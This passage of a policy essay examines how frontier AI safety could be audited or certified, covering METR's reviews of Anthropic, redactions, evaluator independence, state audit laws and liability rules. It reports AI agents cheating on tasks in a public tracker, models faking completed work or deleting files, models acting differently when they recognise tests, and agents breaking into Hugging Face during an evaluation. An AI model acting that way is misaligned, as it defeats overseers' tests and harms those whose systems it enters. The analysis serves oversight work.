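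The nuclear precedent is also weaker evidence for insurance than it looks. American reactors have had federal licences and inspectors throughout, and the regulator can shut a plant down. Private insurers added a second set of inspections to a system already enforced by law, as they had done with boilers and wiring. A government that made AI insurance compulsory without setting its own safety rules would be relying on insurers to regulate safety alone, which they have seldom done.

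## Why the safety of advanced AI is harder to certify

Insurers and governments can't usefully require frontier AI developers to hold a safety certificate until someone can issue a meaningful one. SOC 2 and Cyber Essentials cover fairly well-understood precautions, which auditors can check at thousands of companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and nobody yet knows how to measure its worst risks well.

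### What customers would pay for

Businesses pay for frontier models to do work such as writing code or reading contracts, and a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth almost nothing to any single customer. Suppose a safer model lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. That would be worth $100 million a year to the world. But if the loss would fall evenly on eight billion people, the benefit to a law firm's 100 employees would total about $1.25 a year.

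A certificate could find buyers if it covered failures that hurt customers in their own work, such as a model deleting files or pretending to have finished a task. But the worst dangers may arise before a customer is involved, because developers use their newest models internally to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment when customers use them than when the company does. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) Certifying the product on sale would leave out this internal use, which would need a separate certificate for something customers don't buy.

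### No standard to certify against

A certifier needs a published standard, and no adequate one exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) explains why in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also finds developers' safety claims too general to confirm or refute.

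Suppose a developer says that monitoring "substantially reduces" the risk that its AI agents sabotage its research. An auditor can confirm that the monitoring exists, but no result would show the claim to be false, because "substantially" sets no threshold. A standard could replace the word with a number, such as catching 95% of staged attempts. The auditor could then fail a developer whose monitoring caught only 80%, but nobody knows how well a system that catches staged attempts would catch real ones.

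Test results are also weaker evidence if models behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026) raised this concern in a March review, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own report.

Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than verify existing claims, and wants them to publish as much of it as possible. Developers could then copy one another's successful precautions, which they find hard to share privately for legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies could reach their own conclusions and tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. TRUSTe's critics had to test thousands of websites themselves because they couldn't see how carefully TRUSTe had checked them. But Cotra's proposal is for research that might eventually lead to a standard, so it offers little to a customer who wants a certificate now.

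### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing to a published safety audit of a frontier developer. Most examine parts of the risk reports in which the company explains why it considers the danger from its models low.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that AI could speed up AI research dangerously without fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. A pass-or-fail certificate couldn't have conveyed this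 result, because a pass would have endorsed Anthropic's reasoning and a refusal would have suggested that the model was dangerous.

In the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted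 any part of it but did neither, though METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

METR had much better access for its third piece of work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new arrangement as "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools.

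Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks from 12 August studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. This came to roughly 140 working days on a single question. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a developer's whole management system starts from 28 auditor-days if the developer has 10,000 people working on AI.

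METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

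On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public report, but added in the private version that it might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have known how close to 2 the company thought the speed-up was. METR's review shows what an outside reviewer with access can contribute, even without a standard.

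Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models, so the filing doesn't settle whether METR was right about July.

### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under their agreement, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety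 partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Milgrom's argument that buyers will assume the worst about anything withheld fails when the seller has a legitimate reason not to disclose it. Details of how AI speeds up research could help a rival build dangerous systems sooner, so an honest developer might redact the same details as one with something to hide. Readers then have to interpret hints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), took METR to be implying that the withheld evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. Outsiders can't check whether that is right.

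Ordinary certifiers also keep files confidential, but they follow a published standard and an accreditation body oversees them. METR has neither, so the public must trust its judgement. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. In Gujarat, a second team of engineers measured the same chimneys. Nobody has announced a plan for a second team at Anthropic to make its own estimate from the same data, though it could reach a different one.

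### What an ISO certificate would add

Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a reader can compare the two kinds of scrutiny at the same company.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | METR's October review | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the company manages AI, within a stated scope | The company's case that risk from misalignment is low | How fast the company's models are improving, and why |
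| Evidence | Documents, interviews and samples of records | The internal risk report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR, without payment from Anthropic | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models |
| What Anthropic can withhold | The audit report | Anything, but it withheld nothing | Non-public information, and it withheld a lot |
| Result | A pass | Risk probably low, but the case for it inadequate | About twice the earlier pace, with wide uncertainty |

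The certificate would look the same if METR's estimate had been 1.3 or 3, but a customer can read the certificate in a minute and ask a competing developer for the same document. METR's reviews contain far more information about risk, but a purchasing department can't easily turn a forecast with a wide margin of error into a yes or no on a supplier questionnaire.

METR's firmest positive finding about Anthropic's models was that the risk from particular models at a particular time was probably low. It didn't certify the models as safe, and the evidence wouldn't have supported doing so. The November assessment measured progress on benchmark-like tasks, and METR is uncertain how these tasks relate to wider abilities.

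### An auditor with five clients

METR has run pilot risk assessments with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A market this small makes it hard for an auditor to be strict. Suppose a commercial certifier needs $20 million a year to employ enough specialists and charges five developers $4 million each. The developers could easily afford the fee, but refusing one of them a certificate could cost the certifier a fifth of its income, compared with 0.2% for an ISO certifier with 500 clients paying equal fees.

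METR avoids the worst of this by not taking the developers' money, but it depends on them for access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can probably meet the financial condition, but a team that works on Anthropic's premises with Anthropic's equipment and data depends on it operationally.

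Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. One team member on the November work had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution.

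Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two most critical findings of the autumn. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would hardly have called the risk report far from adequate, or shown that its public wording understated the acceleration. But these findings don't answer the objection about power. When Anthropic dropped the check of its computing power, METR could report this but couldn't insist on doing the check.

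Requiring evaluators to have no ties to the industry would exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models well, because they have worked with the companies that make them. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

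### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator inside a company learns a good deal from employees, who need to know what they are allowed to share. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 has made those limits less clear. The company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

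*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

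The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Either way, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator may answer the next evaluator more cautiously. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, but if staff have to guess what they may share, an evaluator can't be sure of hearing bad news. A written agreement could reduce this problem by specifying what staff may share, through which channels, and who decides in doubtful cases.

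### How long a finding lasts

Frontier models change too quickly for a yearly certificate. The August risk report described Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 14 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The delay matters more because METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and each new model weakens that reason.

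If METR's estimate is right, AI is progressing about twice as fast as before, so certificates go out of date about twice as fast. A three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would span about six years of progress at the earlier rate, and its surveillance audits don't measure a new model's abilities.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments can include models that the company uses but hasn't released, and each can correct mistakes in the one before. But they require many more evaluators. METR's November work addressed a single question, and repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 2,800 working days a year. That is roughly 13 full-time people, or more than a third of METR's staff.

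### Free rankings of models

Customers can also learn about models without waiting for developers to apply for a label. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a free public record of its own tests. One set of tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on their tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
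|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Voluntary certification would probably never have revealed the last two results, because a developer that expects to fail doesn't apply. Gray Swan can test any model it can buy access to, so it avoids the selection problem that damaged TRUSTe's seal. Two of Google's models differ almost eightfold, and a customer couldn't learn which one to avoid from an audit of Google's management system.

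Small differences in the ranking deserve less weight. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's could therefore come from a single scenario, but the gap between 8% and 51% is too large for that.

Someone still has to pay for free rankings. Gray Swan sells AI security services, so the tracker presumably serves as advertising. That is a weaker conflict of interest than taking a fee from each model's developer, but those developers are also potential customers for its testing. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model ranked first. These ties don't show that the ranking is biased, but they are a good reason to publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

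The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether customers use it. Customers have more reason to care about cheating than about catastrophe, since an agent that fakes a test result wastes their own money. But some may keep using a cheap model that often cheats because they check its work anyway. A marketplace that sells access to many models could find out whether the tracker's results affect customers' choices by comparing each model's sales before and after the results appeared.

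The tracker makes a paid certificate less valuable for behaviour that Gray Swan already measures. Suppose a certifier awarded a badge to every model that cheats in fewer than 10% of runs. The top three models in the table would all qualify, and a customer who had seen the free figures would learn nothing new from the badge. But the tracker could help sell narrower certificates. A hospital that learns how much models differ may want tests of the particular agent it is buying, with its own instructions and access to records, which a general ranking doesn't cover.

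Outsiders also can't rank a developer's unreleased models or inspect its internal monitoring. Only an evaluator with access can examine these, and that access costs far more to arrange than a test of a public model.

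## Proposals for creating demand for frontier safety certification

Frontier developers have little commercial reason to pay for an audit they might fail, so most proposals for certifying them add an outside incentive. Governments could protect certified developers in court or make outside evaluation compulsory, and insurers or shareholders could insist on such evaluation. Each proposal must also specify who chooses the auditor and what a developer loses if the audit goes badly. Many earlier schemes were weak on these points.

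### Private regulators approved by the state

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market for regulation. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that outcome, and require every company in the industry to hire one. Companies could choose their regulator, which would give regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licences of regulators that fail.

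Under this plan, a company can't operate legally without a regulator, so demand doesn't depend on customers. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 to recognise similar bodies, called independent verification organisations, but neither requires developers to use one.

The March 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to seek certification by making it a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), pointed out that the defence would protect even a company that put a certified driving system on the road after noticing serious safety problems. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to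 disprove.

The version enacted in September 2026 is much weaker. It makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of losing an injury lawsuit for $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million a year, and verification costs $2 million a year. If the presumption in the original bill would have cut the chance of losing by 30%, verification would have saved the developer an expected $3 million a year, more than it costs. If the enacted rule cuts that chance by only 5%, verification saves an expected $500,000 a year, less than it costs.

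| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | Yearly saving in this example |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence | $10 million |
| April 2025 | Presumption of due care | $3 million |
| Law of September 2026 | Relevant evidence | $0.5 million |

Even 5% may be too high. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, told the senate committee that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed industry standards.

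But the complete defence would have been most valuable to the most dangerous developers. A developer careless enough to have a 10% chance of the same loss would have saved $50 million a year, so it would have had five times the incentive to find a verifier willing to pass it.

As enacted, SB 813 is closer to a credential for auditors than to a certificate for AI models. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide which auditors qualify as verifiers. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the law sets no minimum safety level for models. A developer can get the legal benefit once an audit has been performed, even if it didn't pass. The developer may pay the verifier at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

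Connecticut's version is a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as House Bill 5222, lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and measurable targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a verifier itself, incorrectly describes Connecticut's verifiers as checking AI products against safety standards set by the state.

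A developer in Connecticut can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues for injury or property damage, and only for a risk that the verification covers. The developer can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the developer also loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

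Because of these limits, verification would help in few cases. The pilot covers privacy harms, for example, but a developer can't cite its verification against them in a privacy lawsuit. Ardent would gain nothing, because a rejected jobseeker would normally sue for discrimination rather than injury. A verified developer might be slightly worse off when the state sues, since without the act a judge could have considered its outside audit.

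Connecticut must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the state may know whether any developers applied, but it will have had little time to find out whether verified models cause less harm.

### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

The senate committee's analysis warned that verifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards, which could lead to a race to the bottom. California's ban on fees that depend on the outcome of the assessment doesn't remove this reason, because a verifier that fails a client can still lose that client's future fees, as TRUSTe could.

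Europe's experience with medical devices shows that government approval of private certifiers isn't enough by itself. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices choose and pay a government-approved certifier. One of these certifiers, TÜV Rheinland, audited the quality system of the French company PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the silicone beforehand. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants by the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The European Union later required unannounced visits and stricter supervision of certifiers.

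Hadfield and Clark answer that a government can supervise a few private regulators more easily than a whole industry. Connecticut has adopted part of this approach. The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

This threat may be too weak when the harm is rare. Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay $4 million a year, and its approval lasts another three years. Refusing one careless client would cost it $12 million in fees, while losing its approval immediately would cost it $60 million. If it loses approval only after a disaster, and the chance of one is 1%, passing the careless client has an expected cost of $600,000. Refusing the client would make financial sense only if the chance of losing approval were above 20%.

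The state could reach that figure by repeating a sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, instead of waiting for disasters. In a 2023 paper, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used game theory to model a regulatory market and found that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, partly because AI companies adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators are looking. They recommended that governments reward every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. A government can do this only if it has its own way of finding out what a regulator missed.

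Neither state has promised to repeat audits. The small number of frontier developers also weakens the argument for competition. If five developers used Connecticut's maximum of five verifiers, each verifier would have one client on average, and losing that client would put it out of business.

### Laws that require outside evaluation

Lawmakers could make evaluation compulsory, so that demand no longer depends on developers choosing it. The European Union has come close to this for the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the law another way.

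A developer that signs the code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model. It may skip these tests if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers no reason to help new ones get started.

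The code shares some weaknesses with ISO/IEC 42001, because the developer chooses its evaluators and sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. But the AI Act has stronger enforcement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and restrict a model's sale. It can also test a model itself or appoint its own experts to do so, so a developer can't rely on a lenient evaluator's report going unchecked.

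American state laws are mostly weaker. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish safety information but don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits. Its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in January 2028.

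California's legislature had considered similar rules several times. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots that at some stage included independent audits, and notes that none had become law with such a requirement by July 2026. Trade associations opposing one bill called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The waiting problem therefore affects lawmakers too. They hesitate to require audits before there are enough auditors, and few firms will train auditors until audits are required. Illinois avoided this problem by setting a date 18 months ahead. The Illinois bill's sponsor also argued that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

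In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor and must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes its internal controls and lists any conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary, and the attorney general can read the full report. A developer with a poor report doesn't have to withdraw its model, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million for each violation. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company at the act's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

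Much of the act requires a developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. An auditor could therefore find a company with a weak framework fully compliant, as under ISO/IEC 42001. However, one large advantage of the Illinois audit is that a developer can't avoid it by deciding that customers don't care.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill with stricter rules for auditors. A federal centre would license verifiers and could suspend or revoke their licences. A licensed verifier would examine each large developer twice a year, with access to staff and unredacted documents. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. The bill might therefore introduce federal audits but override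 state rules such as those in Illinois.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic supported compulsory evaluation in June, but a bill it circulated that autumn divided people who had expected the company to favour strict rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes in a June essay, which the assembly committee quotes, and proposed that a public body be able to block the release of models that didn't meet high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* that month to turn the idea into policy. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if their developers earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

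The framework would require evaluators to publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate. That would help readers who now have to guess why evidence is missing. The framework also suggests that governments explore licences for evaluators and arrange pooled funding, similar to the common fund that paid the auditors in Gujarat, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer.

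*Politico* published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

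The government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

The proof requirement would mean that a bad evaluation hurts a developer much less. METR's October review found that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but that the company's case for that conclusion was far from adequate. An inadequate case could be a reason to withhold approval under the June essay's comparison with aircraft, but the draft bill could let the model stay on sale, because a poor argument for safety doesn't prove imminent danger.

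Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now, and that it could prevent stronger laws later. The second concern is partly about overriding state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said such an override should be "surgical", but a broad one could cancel audits like those in Illinois.

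Anthropic replied that the draft translated its June framework into legal language. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill shows what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would revise the text. The promised revision mainly concerned the wording on state laws, so it didn't fully answer the objection about proof.

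The next month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed stronger measures, including compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would create demand for fast evaluations, because late evaluations would delay developers. METR's 11-week study of research speed at Anthropic would have fitted into 90 days, but METR's October review, published 14 weeks after the date of the models it described, would have been too late.

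David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Anthropic's position makes this a fair concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the current race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A waiting period for everyone could help the leading company stay ahead, and a yearly evaluation takes a smaller share of a large developer's income than of a new rival's. But the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most start-ups, and a government power to stop training would threaten Anthropic as much as anyone.

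The rules differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| Design | Who sets the goals | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What a developer gains | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government | The developer, from a licensed list | Permission to operate | It can't operate legally |
| California's SB 813 | Auditors, using standards the state recognises | The developer | Relevant evidence in lawsuits | No penalty |
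| Connecticut's pilot | Verifiers, with state approval | The developer chooses; the act leaves payment open | Evidence in some private lawsuits | No verification |
| EU code of practice | The developer, within the AI Act | The developer | An accepted way to comply with the Act | Possible fines or limits on sale |
| Illinois's act | The developer, within the act | The developer | Compliance with the act | Bad publicity and possible penalties |
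| Anthropic's draft bill | The bill, which lists the risks | The developer, from a register | Compliance with the law | The government must prove imminent danger to block the model |

### Audits at four levels of assurance

Few of these laws specify how thorough an evaluation must be. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest of its four assurance levels is a short audit with limited access, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

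At Level 1, auditors have a fixed period to examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the developer tells them. This is close to the outside testing that developers already buy. At Level 2, they see more internal documents, speak to more staff and look at the company as a whole. At Level 3, they need enough access to confirm the important claims independently. At Level 4, they would need permanent access and ways to detect hidden models or falsified records, which nobody can yet do reliably.

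Each level would suit a different relying party. A corporate customer that wants to know whether a model deletes files might be satisfied with Level 1. An insurer with $500 million at risk has reason to ask for Level 2 or 3, in case the developer left something out. Level 4, which AVERI calls "treaty-grade", would mainly interest governments that had signed a treaty limiting AI development and didn't trust one another to keep it.

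The levels could give developers a reason to hire thorough auditors, which SOC 2 often fails to give suppliers. A bank could ask for "at least Level 2" without understanding the audit methods. Some developers might go a level above what a law required, as ASUS did with its routers in Singapore.

But AVERI's levels rate the audit rather than the developer. A Level 3 audit might show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, while a much safer competitor has only a Level 1 report. Purchasing departments could easily mistake "Level 3" for a safety score. Developers would also prefer to buy a deep audit only when they expected to do well, so customers would need to read the findings as well as the level.

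Higher levels also require a developer to give up control. Even with the access METR had, Anthropic could drop a check partway through. An auditor at Levels 3 and 4 must be able to continue when the developer wants to stop. Few companies will agree to that unless a law or a very large contract requires it.

### Certificates as evidence in court

Legal protection is the only benefit a state can offer without spending money or forcing anyone to apply for certification. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence, but not proof, that a company was careful. SB 813's final wording mostly repeats this approach, so it adds little demand for certification.

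Stronger liability protection does attract applicants. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the US Department of Homeland Security can approve products and services that protect against terrorism. If an approved product fails in a terrorist attack, the seller's liability can't exceed its insurance cover. The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including security procedures at sports stadiums. But here a public body decides who qualifies, so applicants can't shop for a lenient certifier.

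The California senate committee objected mainly that strong protection would remove a developer's reason to stay careful after certification. A certified company could learn of a new danger, ignore it, and still win in court. Its business customers would have a reason not to look for problems, since their misconduct couldn't be intentional if they didn't know about them. The injured person would have to bear the cost.

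Some states have used smaller rewards for cybersecurity. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. Connecticut passed a more limited law in 2021, which protects such companies from punitive damages (extra payments meant to punish) but leaves them liable for actual losses. A rule like Connecticut's for frontier AI would give developers a reason to seek certification while still letting victims recover their losses if an auditor made a mistake. But in both states a company can show that it follows the standard without buying a certificate, so a similar AI law might increase demand for good practice more than for audits.

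California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how an outside audit could help either side. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could have cited an earlier audit that found such agents securely isolated, while an audit warning that they could escape would have been among the state's best evidence.

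The harm also occurred during testing, so a certificate for models on sale would probably have been irrelevant. In Connecticut, OpenAI couldn't have used a verification under the pilot, because the state was suing. California's new law has no such restriction, but the state has until 2028 to identify the standards.

Lawsuits alone may lead a developer to improve its safeguards but avoid audits, because an audit puts weaknesses in writing. Lawsuits create demand for certificates more reliably if courts also count the lack of an audit against a developer, which is more likely once most of its competitors have been audited.

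### Whether shareholders would ask for an audit

Investors have sometimes demanded outside assurance that the law did not yet require. The economist George Benston found that independent accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, several years before federal law made audits mandatory. Those audits covered profits and debts, which determine what a share is worth. A safety audit mainly matters to shareholders if an accident would cost the company money.

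A public listing gives an AI company more reason to commission independent safety audits. Brundage has argued that shareholders could sue a listed company that lacked such audits if a hidden safety problem later caused its share price to fall. An audit would help directors show that they had looked for problems, but they could reduce the risk of a lawsuit more cheaply by making fewer claims about safety.

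The largest index funds have more reason than most to care about catastrophes, because they own part of nearly every listed company. Suppose again that a safer model reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, that listed companies would bear half the damage, and that a fund owns 5% of the market. The fund would lose $25 billion, so the safer model would be worth $2.5 million a year to it. That is still less than the $4 million a certifier might charge one developer, but three or four such funds together would have reason to pay.

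Such funds may have little power to insist. According to Anthropic's filing for its share offering, public shareholders have almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held for the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Investors could refuse to buy the shares, or buy them only at a lower price, but an index fund generally has to buy whatever is in its index. Anthropic's growth attracts many other investors, and Karpf notes that the company has been promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. An audit that delayed a new model by a few months could cost these investors more than they expect to lose from an accident.

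### The case for a public licence

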